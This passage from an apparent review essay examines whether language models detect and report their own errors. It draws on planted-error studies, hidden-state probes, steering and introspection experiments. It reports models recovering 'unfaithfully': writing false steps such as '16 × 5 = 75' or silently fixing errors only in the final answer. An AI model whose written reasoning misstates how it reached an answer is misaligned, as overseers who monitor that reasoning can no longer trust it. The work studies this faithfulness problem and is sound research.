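Yuan and colleagues call the signal they found "not causal", while Kumaran and colleagues found that changing hidden states changes the model's verdict. These results are compatible because the researchers were trying to change different things. For example, if a model has answered that the capital of Australia is Sydney, an error signal could cause it to reject that answer without leading it to produce "Canberra".

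Yuan and colleagues measured only whether the final answers became right, not whether steering made the models less confident, more likely to reject their answers or more likely to backtrack. Steering along the value axis changed how often a model backtracked, and Theron's inserted figures changed how often models reconsidered. A signal could have effects like these without changing accuracy much, especially if it causes as many unnecessary revisions as useful ones.

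Two of the four attempts, choosing among finished solutions and asking for a revision, also could not show whether the model uses the signal, because they do not intervene on its hidden states. Patching does, but it made the smaller model's output incoherent and reduced its accuracy to zero, which would happen whatever the signal normally did. Steering and subtraction had small or uncertain effects on accuracy. The results support saying that the interventions did not repair the reasoning, but calling the signal "not causal" goes beyond what the experiments tested.

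### Errors that the model endorses

The most direct evidence that a model registers an error without reporting it would be an answer that the model says is correct while its hidden states indicate that it is wrong. Whether a probe can find such cases depends on what researchers trained it to predict.

Kumaran and colleagues' main probe predicts the model's verdict. Out of 100 wrong answers, Gemma rejects about 32 and endorses the other 68. A perfect verdict probe would flag only those 32, so it could not be used to detect errors that the model goes on to endorse. The actual probe came close to this, since its score had a correlation of 0.91 with the strength of the verdict and only 0.46 with whether the answer was right.

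A probe trained on correctness could in principle flag all 100, and the endorsed answers among them would be candidates for unreported errors. Yuan and colleagues trained a probe of this kind, as did Orgad and colleagues, who used theirs to choose among 30 sampled answers to each question. Orgad and colleagues' probe often picked the right answer to questions that the model usually got wrong, improving accuracy by 30 to 40 points in some groups of trivia questions. Differences in question difficulty cannot explain this, because the probe was choosing among answers to the same question. But the model was not asked to judge those answers, and it might have rejected the wrong ones if it had been.

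Kumaran and colleagues report a sign that models had registered some of the errors they endorsed. After giving its verdict, the model had to say what it believed the correct answer was. Gemma changed 27% of the wrong answers it had just called correct, and the line-break probe could predict which ones (AUROC 0.87, compared with 0.56 for the outward measures). Qwen changed 17% of the wrong answers it had endorsed. For Qwen, the researchers also report the rate for endorsed right answers, which was below 1%.

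Qwen therefore behaved differently after errors than after correct answers, even when its verdict was the same, which meets the definition of implicit error detection. Difficulty could again explain this, since right answers come mostly from easier questions and a model may be more likely to change its answers to harder ones. To rule this out, researchers could sample several answers to the same question, keep only those that the model endorses, and compare how often it changes the right and wrong ones. If it still changed the wrong ones more often, it would be responding to the answer and not just to the question.

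## Do models correct mistakes without saying so?

Language models sometimes write down a wrong step and still reach the right answer without mentioning the mistake. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, an early study of how this happens, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) tested three ordinary language models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B) and told them to think step by step.

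The researchers took each model's correct solutions to arithmetic word problems from four collections. They changed one number in each solution, deleted everything after it and had the same model continue from there. In one problem, Terry eats 60 yogurts, which come in sets of four for 5 dollars, so he needs 15 sets. Suppose the researchers change the 15 to 16. A model that carries the error forward will answer 80 dollars. A model that writes "that should be 15" and answers 75 has acknowledged the mistake. But a model might also write "16 × 5 = 75", which is a false equation with the correct final answer.

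Yee and colleagues call a recovery "faithful" if the model identifies the error in its text, and "unfaithful" if the right value appears without explanation. The three students who sorted the recoveries by hand also counted a recovery as faithful if the model, without mentioning an error, redid the calculation or stated the right value straight away. Some of the faithful recoveries are therefore unacknowledged corrections too, and the number of unfaithful recoveries is only a minimum count of such corrections.

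In the main comparison, the researchers added either 1 or 101 to the correct number. These are averages over the four collections, as shares of all responses:

| Model | Added to the number | All recoveries | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 1 | 76% | 55% | 21% |
| GPT-4 | 101 | 97% | 87% | 10% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1 | 64% | 3% | 61% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 101 | 89% | 2% | 87% |
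| Llama 3 70B | 1 | 49% | 4% | 44% |
| Llama 3 70B | 101 | 89% | 16% | 73% |

All three models recovered more often from the larger error. In GPT-4 the whole increase was in faithful recoveries, while in the other two it was mostly or entirely in unfaithful ones.

Other changes also affected one kind of recovery much more than the other. Telling Claude 3 Opus to be "careful to notice and fix any mistakes" raised its faithful recoveries from 3% to 15%, while its unfaithful ones fell from 65% to 60%. When the wrong number appeared twice in GPT-4's text instead of once, faithful recoveries fell from 57% to 17%, while unfaithful ones rose from 20% to 25%.

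### One mechanism or two?

Yee and colleagues conclude that separate mechanisms produce faithful and unfaithful recoveries, but a single error signal with two thresholds could produce much of the same pattern. Suppose a weak signal is enough for the model to repair an error, but the model shows the repair in its text only when the signal is strong. If an error becomes harder to detect, some faithful recoveries will turn into unfaithful ones, and some unfaithful ones will turn into failures. Unfaithful recoveries could then stay about as common as before while faithful ones became much rarer, as happened when GPT-4's text contained the wrong number twice.

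This explanation does not fit one result from Claude 3 Opus. When the researchers replaced ten characters in the earlier text with random ones, the model's recoveries rose from 68% to 99%, but its faithful recoveries fell from 3% to below 1%. A stronger error signal should not have made faithful recoveries rarer. The damage may have led the model to rely less on the earlier text and more on the question, in which case it was not correcting the planted error.

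### Silent recoveries in reasoning models

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* describes a similar experiment on four open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and three smaller models related to DeepSeek-R1. For each problem, GPT-5 wrote the start of a chain of thought that ended in an arithmetic error, and the model being tested continued from there. In one problem, Janet has 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for 2 dollars each. After the planted line "3 + 4 = 6", the largest of the three DeepSeek models concluded that she earns 20 dollars. In its final answer, it used 3 + 4 = 7 and said she earns 18 dollars, without mentioning the change.

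On school-level problems, the DeepSeek models corrected 55–78% of errors only in the final answer and less than 6% in the chain of thought. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, corrected 43% in its chain of thought and another 20% only in its final answer.

The models rarely recovered like this from their own errors. When their own reasoning on the same collection reached a wrong conclusion, the final answer was right only about 5–11% of the time. Planted errors also differ from most natural errors. Yee and colleagues examined 74 wrong solutions that GPT-4 had produced by itself and found calculation errors of the kind they planted in only seven.

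Whether a model corrects itself openly seems to depend partly on the style of the text it is continuing. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested nine reasoning models by interrupting their correct reasoning partway through, for example by adding a wrong step. The models nearly always still reached the right answer. Normally about 15% of their sentences expressed doubt, but this share jumped after the interruption and returned to normal within about five sentences. When the researchers instead paraphrased the reasoning so far, which made it sound more assertive, the share fell to about 8% and accuracy also fell.

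Silver, Sun and colleagues found something similar with the reasoning model QwQ in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025). After they altered the start of a solution, QwQ reached the right answer 66% of the time if it had written that start itself, but only 24% of the time if another model had. GPT-5's openings may therefore be one reason the DeepSeek models so rarely corrected themselves openly, especially as GPT-5 had instructions not to hint at any mistake.

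Open correction may matter more for natural errors. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that, among responses in which a model's own reasoning had failed at some point, recovery was 39 percentage points more common when the response contained self-correction.

### Changing an answer without writing anything

Some models reason in hidden states and write only the answer. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* examines one of these, Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its hidden states through the same four layers many times. Its developers trained it with varying numbers of passes, so researchers can see what answer it would give after any pass.

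The researchers gave Huginn 260 four-option multiple-choice questions. In the variant where all the wrong options were plausible, 32% of cases contained a reversal. In a reversal, one answer led for at least three passes in a row, and a different one later led for at least three and became the final answer. One question was what starfish are classified as, given that they aren't fish. Huginn first settled on "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm". In 72% of reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question.

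The new answer was right in 52% of reversals, and cases with a reversal were 34% more accurate than the others. The 34% is probably a relative difference, which would put accuracy without a reversal at about 39%. A difference of 34 percentage points would put it at 18%, which is worse than guessing.

The paper's explanation is that the model notices its error and recovers. A simpler explanation is that similarity in meaning affects the probabilities early and other information affects them later. "Echinoderm" could then become more probable than "fish" without anything in the model treating "fish" as a mistake. The higher accuracy doesn't rule this out. If the most probable answer early on is usually plausible but wrong, cases that move away from it will be right more often than cases that stay with it.

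Reversals can also introduce errors. The study's breakdown of abandoned answers covers only wrong options, so it doesn't show how often Huginn abandoned a right one. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a different looped model whose accuracy on hard Sudoku puzzles peaked at 62.2% and then fell to 58.1% with more passes. In the second half of a long run, it changed its predictions 77 times per puzzle on average and ended with slightly more wrong cells than before.

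*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. The researchers studied two other kinds of model that reason in hidden states, and also found patterns resembling a search in control models that lacked the features supposed to produce them. On one task, removing the hidden reasoning steps from one of these models left its accuracy at about 98%.

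A better test would alter a hidden value that the model needs later and check whether the model restores it. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) describes a model whose developers randomly corrupted such values during training so that it would learn to detect and correct them. If Huginn restored altered values without this training, that would be much stronger evidence of error correction than a change in its favoured answer.

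### Three ways to be right after a wrong step

A model that reaches the right answer after writing a wrong step may have detected the error and corrected it. It may instead have calculated the answer without using the wrong step, for example directly from the question, or made a second error that cancelled the first. A model that writes "16 × 5 = 75" when the right answer is 75 could have done any of the three.

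A model resembles the typists who pressed backspace and then denied having made a mistake only if it registers and repairs the error. If the typists' repairs were genuine, the wrong letter triggered them. A model that calculates the answer independently, by contrast, would have given the same answer if the written step had been right. The closest human equivalent is a correct key press that was already under way and lands just after the wrong one. If a second error cancels the first, the model reaches the right answer by luck.

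Luck cannot explain most of the recoveries from planted errors. After 15 has become 16, a random slip in the multiplication could give 78 or 85 as easily as 75. It is also hard to see why lucky slips should be more common when the planted error is 101 instead of 1. A second error is more likely to cancel the first by chance when there are few possible answers, as in a yes-or-no question, or when both are sign errors. Researchers can check for this by having the model continue from the same wrong step many times. If the recoveries are accidental, the answers should vary, and the right one should be no more common than other nearby values.

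### Was the answer calculated independently?

Independent calculation is much harder to rule out. Yee and colleagues used only problems that the model had already solved, so it could probably have solved many of them again. On hard problems, a model may reach the right answer by a guess or a shortcut. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found that leading models sometimes reach a correct answer through a step that they classify as illogical when asked about it separately.

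The researchers who planted errors in reasoning models tried to rule this out by hiding the question before the model gave its final answer. The DeepSeek models still recovered from 41–67% of the errors on school-level problems. But the chain of thought could contain everything needed to solve the problem again. In the egg problem, it included the 16 eggs, the 3 for breakfast, the 4 for baking and the price, and the model recalculated the result from these numbers in its final answer.

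Still, models take some account of what is written. If they ignored it, the size of the planted error would make no difference, but it made a large one in all three of the models that Yee and colleagues tested. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes ten problems that a model could solve without any written reasoning. When the researchers gave the model a wrong chain of thought from an earlier stage of its training, it repeated the wrong answer on seven of the ten. These results are evidence against the answer being completely independent of the written reasoning, but a model might give less weight to an implausible number without registering that the step was wrong.

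The best evidence that models register errors comes from steering. In the study of planted errors in reasoning models, the researchers compared the models' hidden states during final answers that recovered from a planted error with those during ordinary correct answers. Adding the average difference to the hidden states raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy after planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. Adding it also made all four models 1 to 7 percentage points more accurate at locating errors in solutions they were given to check, so the effect extended beyond their own answers.

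However, these hidden states came from the final answer, where the model was already contradicting its earlier reasoning. The direction may partly represent a tendency to depart from the earlier text, which would also help a model that was solving the problem again.

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, recommends asking the model each question without a chain of thought as a control. If it does just as well without the chain, the experiment provides little evidence about how it uses the written steps. Researchers could also compare three versions of the same solution, with the wrong number, the right number or a blank at the crucial step. A model that does as well after the wrong number as after the blank could just be recalculating the value. If it is instead registering the error, its hidden states should differ between the wrong number and the right one before it starts the repair,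 and removing that difference should make recoveries rarer without reducing accuracy after a blank.

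## Is writing "wait, that is wrong" a report of awareness?

A model that writes "wait, that is wrong" seems to report directly that it registered a mistake, whereas researchers have to infer this when it corrects a mistake silently. If a person wrote the same sentence, most experiments on error awareness would count the error as an aware one. Papers on language models often make a similar inference. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) finds that researchers often use "metacognition" for a model simply revising its output, a use that only loosely matches what psychologists mean by the word.

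### Why a person's report counts

Psychologists rely on people's reports to measure error awareness because they have no better measure. An ERN, a slower response and even a completed correction can all occur when people say they made no error, so none of these is enough to show that a person was aware of the error.

Trusting the answer means assuming that the person understood the question, answered honestly, and noticed the error rather than finding it by inspecting the result, as Logan and Crump's typists seem to have done. Treating the report as evidence of an experience also means assuming that the speaker can have experiences. Experimenters rarely mention this assumption because it is so safe with human volunteers. They know from their own lives what noticing a mistake is like, and the volunteers have similar brains and use the same words in similar situations, whereas a language model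 resembles them only in its words.

A measure that did not need reports would avoid some of these assumptions. Murphy and colleagues had used the Pe to predict presses of the error button well before they happened, so Klein and colleagues asked in 2013 whether researchers could infer awareness from a person's Pe alone. But Klein and colleagues noted that an accurate analysis of the Pe still needs the button press, because the Pe is tied more closely to that press than to the error.

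The method is also circular. Researchers learned what the Pe looks like after aware errors by sorting errors according to people's reports. The Pe might therefore stand in for a missing report, but it cannot show that reports are a good guide to awareness. Kumaran and colleagues' probe, which predicts Gemma's verdict on its own answer, has the same limitation.

### Access and experience

The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes two meanings of "conscious". Information is access-conscious if a person can use it freely in reasoning, action and speech. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. When someone realises they have entered the wrong PIN at a cash machine, they have access consciousness of the error because they can say so, cancel and start again, and the jolt they feel is phenomenally conscious.

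Error-signalling tasks measure access consciousness. If phenomenal consciousness can occur without it, as Block argues, people might briefly feel an error that they do not report. Other philosophers doubt that anyone could have an experience they could not report. The experiments cannot settle this disagreement, because researchers classify errors only by whether participants report them.

Access seems to come in degrees in models, and researchers can study it. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) distinguishes the information a model contains, the information it uses when keeping or abandoning a conclusion, and the information available when it assesses its own reasoning. Goel and colleagues' models contained information about the planted errors but almost never mentioned them. The hidden state after Gemma's answers influenced its verdicts, so the information in that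 state was available for at least one kind of report. Full access would also require the same information to be available for planning the next step, stating confidence and explaining what went wrong.

A self-assessment can also be reliable overall but unreliable when it conflicts with the rest of the system. Agolli gives an invented example in which a system's self-assessment is correct for 920 of 1,000 conclusions, but a separate internal signal determines which conclusions the system keeps. In 101 cases the system keeps a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects, and 57 of those conclusions are well-founded. Agolli does not claim that any existing model works this way, but the example is a reason not to treat a model's "that is wrong" as conclusive about its own reasoning.

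### What two theories of consciousness would require

According to higher-order theories, a person can register an error without being conscious of it. In David Rosenthal's version, a mental state is conscious when the person has a further thought that they are in that state, and this thought does not seem to them to be inferred. A sense of having made an error would therefore be conscious only if the person also thought of themselves as having that sense.

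Whatever the model writes, a higher-order theorist would want to know whether some state inside it represents another of its states. "Wait, that is wrong" does not show this by itself, because "that" refers to a line of text, and the sentence would be just as suitable if someone else had written the line. "I keep writing the wrong number" is about the model, but it could still come from rereading the text.

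Global workspace theories, which Bernard Baars introduced and Stanislas Dehaene and others developed, hold that many specialised processes run unconsciously in the brain and compete for a workspace of limited capacity. Information that enters the workspace becomes available to all of them, and so becomes conscious. On this view, an error signal would be conscious if it reached memory, planning and speech, but not if it stayed within the system for controlling movement. Supporters often treat the P3 wave as a sign that information has become widely available in this way, which would fit the idea that the Pe is a kind of P3.

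A chain of thought resembles a workspace in some ways, because every later step can draw on what the model has written, including the judgment "that is wrong". But in that case, writing the judgment makes it available, so the sentence does not report an error that was already conscious.

To meet the theory's requirement before writing anything, the model would need an error signal that had already reached many of its internal processes. The value axis comes fairly close, because it affects both backtracking and the model's expectation of success. But it seems to reflect doubt more than detection of a mistake, and the steering experiments did not test whether signals compete for limited space.

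### Three explanations of the same sentence

Suppose a model writes "3 + 4 = 6. Wait, that is wrong." The second sentence could be a learned phrase, which the model writes because it is common at that point in similar texts, whether or not there is a mistake. It could be a report caused by an internal error signal that arose as the model produced the 6. Or the model could have reread the line and found the mistake as it would in anyone else's text.

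An internal signal is hard to distinguish from rereading, because a standard language model has no separate memory of writing the text. Its hidden states depend only on its weights and the text so far, and running the text through the model again recreates them. But the hidden states contain information that the text does not, such as which token the model favoured. If the model gave 7 a probability of 90% and the software sampled 6, a later step could compare the favoured token with the one in the text. This would resemble the comparison of intended and actual responses that many theorists propose for the ERN. A different model reading the same text could use only its own probabilities.

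The explanations make different predictions about how often the phrase appears and who detects the errors:

| What researchers do | Learned phrase | Internal signal | Rereading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the step wrong and change nothing else | No effect | Phrase more common | Phrase more common |
| Alter hidden states from before the step, but not the text | No effect | Phrase more or less common | No effect |
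| Have an equally capable model check the text | Depends on that model's habits | Author detects more errors | Both detect errors equally well |

The second test works only if the model can still read the step correctly, since damaged hidden states could also interfere with rereading.

Kou and colleagues effectively ran the first test by planting errors. Revision markers were more common after the planted errors, so habit does not explain all the markers, though it may explain many of those that followed correct steps.

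Inserting "Wait" can also prompt a reconsideration, as Kou and colleagues found. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) added "Wait" after errors planted in models' answers. The accuracy of DeepSeek-V3, a model without reasoning training, rose from 57% to 90%, close to the 91% of its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. Tsui had inserted the word, so it did not report anything in the model, but it still led the model to correct errors.

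### Does it matter who wrote the mistake?

If models check their own text as they would anyone else's, they should correct an error equally often whoever appears to have written it. Tsui placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. On average, 14 open models without reasoning training were 64.5% less likely to reach the right result when the error was in their own answer. For example, one model corrected a user who gave 3 as the answer to 1 + 1, but did not correct the same answer when it appeared as its own. Reasoning models showed little or no difference.

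The ordinary models were therefore worse at correcting their own text than anyone else's, whereas special insight would make them better at it. In two small models, Tsui reduced this problem by steering the hidden states towards the pattern for a user's message. The reasoning models fit the rereading explanation better. However, the errors in both of Tsui's conditions came from outside the model, so the comparison shows the effect of labelling text as the model's own, not the effect of the model having written it.

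Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, used text the models had really written. They warned four reasoning models that someone might have altered the chain of thought in front of them, and asked whether it had been altered. The models detected changes to other models' chains about as well as changes to their own. We would expect this if they detected changes by rereading the text, although detecting an alteration is not the same as detecting a mistake.

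The best evidence for an internal signal comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026). Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind. Lindsey replaced its answer with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also added a direction for "bread" to its hidden states during the earlier sentence, the model more often claimed the word as its own and made up a reason for having thought of it. Adding the direction after the word had appeared did not have this effect.

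The model's answer therefore depended on its earlier states and not just on the text. It could also be led to label an output as its own when it was not, much as the typists accepted blame for the computer's errors.

This kind of signal would miss some reasoning mistakes. A model can detect that "bread" was not the word it favoured, but if it confidently writes "3 + 4 = 6", there is no mismatch because 6 was the answer it favoured. It would have to find the error another way, such as by checking the sum again.

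### Can models report their own internal states?

Philosophers say that people have privileged access to their own minds. For example, people can know that they are hungry without observing their own behaviour. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) applies a strict version of this idea to models, in which a model has privileged access only if it can use information from its internal states that an observer could not reliably recover from its input and output. The paper describes an earlier experiment in which models reported their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choices are. The models generally reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting was, and another model could guess the temperature just as well from the text.

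Lindsey tested for privileged access by adding concepts to models' hidden states and asking the models whether they detected an "injected thought". At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms. Lindsey requires an introspective report to be accurate and to depend causally on the state it describes, without that influence passing through the model's written output. This rules out reports based on rereading. The report must also come from an internal representation of the state, and Lindsey acknowledges having only indirect evidence of that.

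Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model could pass Lindsey's test by detecting only that something was unusual. They added trials that left the hidden states alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often reported an injected thought on these trials too. When the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the prompt, neither reliably distinguished the two kinds of interference.

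Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own hidden states. Simple classifiers that saw only the input words predicted the labels as well as the models did. When the labels no longer matched the meaning of the text, the models did little better than always choosing the most common label.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not establish introspection in the strong sense, which requires a system to represent its own states as such. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers in a hidden state became large enough. Its reports would be accurate and caused by the hidden state, but nothing in it would represent the hidden state as a hidden state. They acknowledge that even a model that passed their three-way test might work like this. They could not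 run the test on Claude.

Their criticism seems right for introspection, but error awareness in the experimental sense requires less. A person who presses the error button because something felt off counts as aware, even if they cannot say what went wrong. Nozari's conflict monitor similarly signals that something is wrong without identifying the error, and people may detect many of their own errors that way.

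### Replies to the criticism

Later work has mostly extended this criticism. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's hidden states during one of nine sentences and asked it which sentence was affected. The model answered correctly 90% of the time. But a probe identified the sentence 37% of the time in an untrained network, compared with 11% for guessing. The disturbance evidently leaves a trace that spreads easily through such a network, so a model could report it without having a general ability to inspect its internal states.

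Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, studied states that arise naturally. They trained a small model to report the activity of one of its own neurons (a single unit in its network), and its reports matched the real values well. But when they overwrote the neuron's value, the reports often did not match the new value. The model had learned to estimate the value from other signals that usually went with it, which they call causal bypass. A model might likewise write "that is wrong" at the right moments because the problem looks hard, not because it has detected the error.

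Tang and colleagues largely fixed the problem by including overwritten values in the training, though the ability did not extend to neurons or layers outside the training. Models can therefore produce causally grounded self-reports, but accuracy alone does not show that a model's reports are causally grounded.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) provides the strongest support for Lindsey's side. It appeared before the criticism, and Singh and colleagues cite it as a first step towards the evidence they want. The paper identified features inside Google's Gemma 3 27B that respond to many kinds of injected disturbance and suppress later features that produce the answer "no". Naming the injected concept depended on largely separate mechanisms. Removing a direction associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. Some of the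 model's missed detections therefore seem to reflect reluctance to report, as in cautious human participants.

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model normally answered that no concept had been injected, even though its middle layers carried clear signs of the injection. Giving it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised the share of injections it reported from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by 0.6%. Reluctance may not explain every failure, though. In *Anosognosia in LLMs* (Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata, 2026), models' hidden states showed almost perfectly whether their weights had been compressed, but the models could not reliably report it. After training, they could report the kinds of compression they had been trained on, but not new ones.

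### Does a model know more about its errors than an observer does?

Most of these experiments concern injected concepts or single neurons. The question most relevant to error reports is whether a model has information about its own correctness that other models lack. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) describes training Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers were correct. Neither model had an advantage in judging its own answers.

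In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) suspected that such comparisons hide private information, because models tend to fail on the same questions. They therefore tested probes on questions that one model answered correctly and another did not. A model's own hidden states predicted its correctness about 5% better than another model's did on factual questions, but no better on mathematics. The probes used hidden states from the question alone, so they predicted errors before the model answered rather than detecting errors it had made. The mathematics result is still relevant to backtracking, because much of the research on backtracking uses mathematics problems.

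Other results give more support to the idea that models have self-knowledge. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its answers help predict its behaviour better than explanations by other models that gave the same answers. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o to make choices using randomly chosen weights for features such as the size of a flat. The weights were never stated in training, but the model's reports of them had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights it actually used. The model might have stored the weights as facts about itself, without monitoring any particular decision.

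The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on privileged access mixed, which seems fair. None of these experiments tested whether a reasoning model relies on such access when it writes that its reasoning contains a mistake.

### Learning the words from other people

Models learned to write "I made a mistake" from people, so they might write it whether or not they were aware of anything. Lindsey raises the same worry about introspection in general, because training data include examples of how introspective people talk. But people also learn the words for their mistakes from others, just as they learn "ouch", so whether the words report awareness depends on what causes the speaker to use them now.

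This is a good reply, but the two kinds of learning differ. Adults tend to say "oops" when a child has just dropped something, so the child can connect the word with their own slips. A model that learns to predict human text connects the phrase with other people's mistakes on a page, which is closer to practice in rereading. It could connect the phrase with its own states later, when developers train it on its own attempts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* offers some evidence that the stage of training matters. Base models could not distinguish between having a concept injected and not. Fine-tuning on example responses did not change this, but training on pairs of better and worse responses did.

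Imitation is a harder problem for claims about experience. When people describe the jolt of noticing a mistake, the obvious explanation is that they have felt it. A model could write the same thing by imitating descriptions in its training data from people who had felt it, so its words are much weaker evidence that it feels anything.

### What a causally grounded report would show

Suppose researchers found a signal that arose when a reasoning model made a mistake, and that, with the text unchanged, the model wrote "that is wrong" when they turned the signal on but not when they turned it off. Suppose also that the model could say which step was wrong, and that it was better at finding its own mistakes than an equally capable reader was. Then "that is wrong" would be a report of something inside the model, and not just a habit or a judgment based on reading the text. It would be at least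 as good a sign of error awareness, in the experimental sense, as a person pressing an error button. If the same signal also guided the model's plans and its stated confidence, the error would come close to being access-conscious in Block's sense.

Researchers could then look for features that the theories of consciousness require, such as a state that represents the error signal as the model's own, or a limited workspace that broadcasts it. But these features would be evidence of experience only if the theory that requires them were true and applied to systems very unlike brains. Much of the support for both theories comes from experiments that relied on human reports and therefore assumed that the speaker has experiences. Lindsey draws no conclusion about subjective experience from the injection experiments, and an error report caused by an internal error signal would not justify one either.

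## Does the human distinction carry over to models?

Sorting a model's errors into aware and unaware makes sense only if registering, correcting and reporting an error are related in models roughly as they are in people. In the comparison below, "shown" means researchers have found the same result in experiments on models as in people. "Partly shown" means they have found it only in some settings, or with mixed results.

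| | People | Language models | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | The ERN peaks within about 100 milliseconds after a wrong response, and the Pe follows at 200 to 500 | Some signals follow an error, but others are present before the model has written anything | Partly shown |
| Source of the signal | Information that the person did not use to choose the response, such as evidence that arrived late | For trivia questions, a signal partly separate from the one behind the answer | Partly shown |
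| Independence of early and late signals | People can report errors, and show a Pe, without a measurable ERN | Nobody has looked for two error signals that come apart in this way | Untested |
| Link to report | The Pe follows reports closely, the ERN only loosely | One signal influences the verdict when researchers ask for it, but models rarely mention some planted errors that a probe detects easily | Partly shown |
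| Effect on behaviour | People often correct errors, sometimes without reporting them | Planted errors make revision more likely, and steering one signal changes how often a model backtracks | Shown |

The one full match is weak evidence of awareness, because any system that corrects errors will behave differently after them. The untested row matters more, because much of the evidence for two kinds of error monitoring in people comes from the separation of the ERN from the Pe.

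Models may also monitor themselves in more than one way. Lindsey found that two of the introspective abilities of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were most sensitive to changes in the same layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. The ability to disown an inserted word was most sensitive to changes in an earlier layer. However, none of these abilities involves noticing an ordinary mistake.

### Signals that come before the error

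The ERN follows a response, but some signals in models come earlier. Jiang and colleagues read the value axis on 55,000 prompts from a website where people compare chatbots. They took each reading at the last token before Qwen3-8B began its reply, when it had not yet made any errors in answering. The prompts with the lowest readings included "is Taiwan China?" and a request for a paragraph about Strathaven in Scotland. Those with the highest readings asked for a figure from a passage in a fixed format.

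Similarly, a person who reads a hard exam question may expect to get it wrong before writing anything, but that expectation is not error awareness.

The timing also differs between models. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, the probe's scores for right and wrong solutions were furthest apart at the first step in a model with three billion parameters. In a model with seven billion, the gap grew from 0.11 to 0.38 over the solution. This growth could mean that the model was registering errors as it made them, but it could also reflect forecasting, since forecasts tend to improve as more of a solution becomes available.

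The signals that follow planted errors are the clearest counterparts of the ERN because they depend on the error itself, but even these may be simpler than they look. In the experiment by Goel and colleagues, the first layer alone raised the probe's AUROC from 0.5 to about 0.9. One layer seems too little to redo the calculation, so the probe may mostly have responded to a number that looked out of place. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the planted answers differed from the right ones in surface features such as digits, units and size.

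The word "wait" also appears at different points in the reasoning. *Oops, Wait* (2026) sorted occurrences of the word by whether they came before or after a sudden jump in the probability of the answer. Those before the jump tended to continue or reconsider the reasoning ("Wait, but actually ..."). Those after the jump, which cannot have caused it, tended to introduce a check of what the model had already settled on.

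### The case for unaware correction

A model seems to have much of what it needs to correct a mistake before it mentions it. Its hidden states differ after planted errors, and its value-axis reading drops just before it backtracks. A typist can press backspace as a practised response to an internal signal, without judging that anything went wrong, and a model could write "wait" in the same way.

The study of planted errors in reasoning models implies this view by calling unmentioned corrections "hidden self-correction". Jiang and colleagues come close to it for open backtracking. They conclude that the value signal helps determine whether the model continues or changes direction, and their account does not require the model to judge that it has made a mistake.

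Models usually announce their backtracking, which is the main difficulty in comparing it with the typists' unaware repairs. Those repairs counted as unaware because the typists denied the error when asked, whereas a model that writes "I made a mistake" states that it made one. Defending the comparison would require arguing that the model's words are not a report. That is plausible for "wait", which also appeared after more than a third of the correct passages in the test by Kou and colleagues. It is much less plausible for a sentence that correctly identifies the wrong step.

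Corrections that the model never mentions avoid this difficulty. But the model may have calculated those answers afresh, in which case it corrected nothing.

### The case for aware recognition

Researchers who count backtracks often include awareness in the definition, as *CEDAR-GRPO* does. *AbductionBench* (2026), a test of how well models find explanations, uses a language model to count both backtracks and unresolved contradictions. Its instructions describe them as the same event "split by whether the model noticed". This split has no obvious category for a model that corrects an error without mentioning it, and it assumes that an explicit correction shows the model noticed the error.

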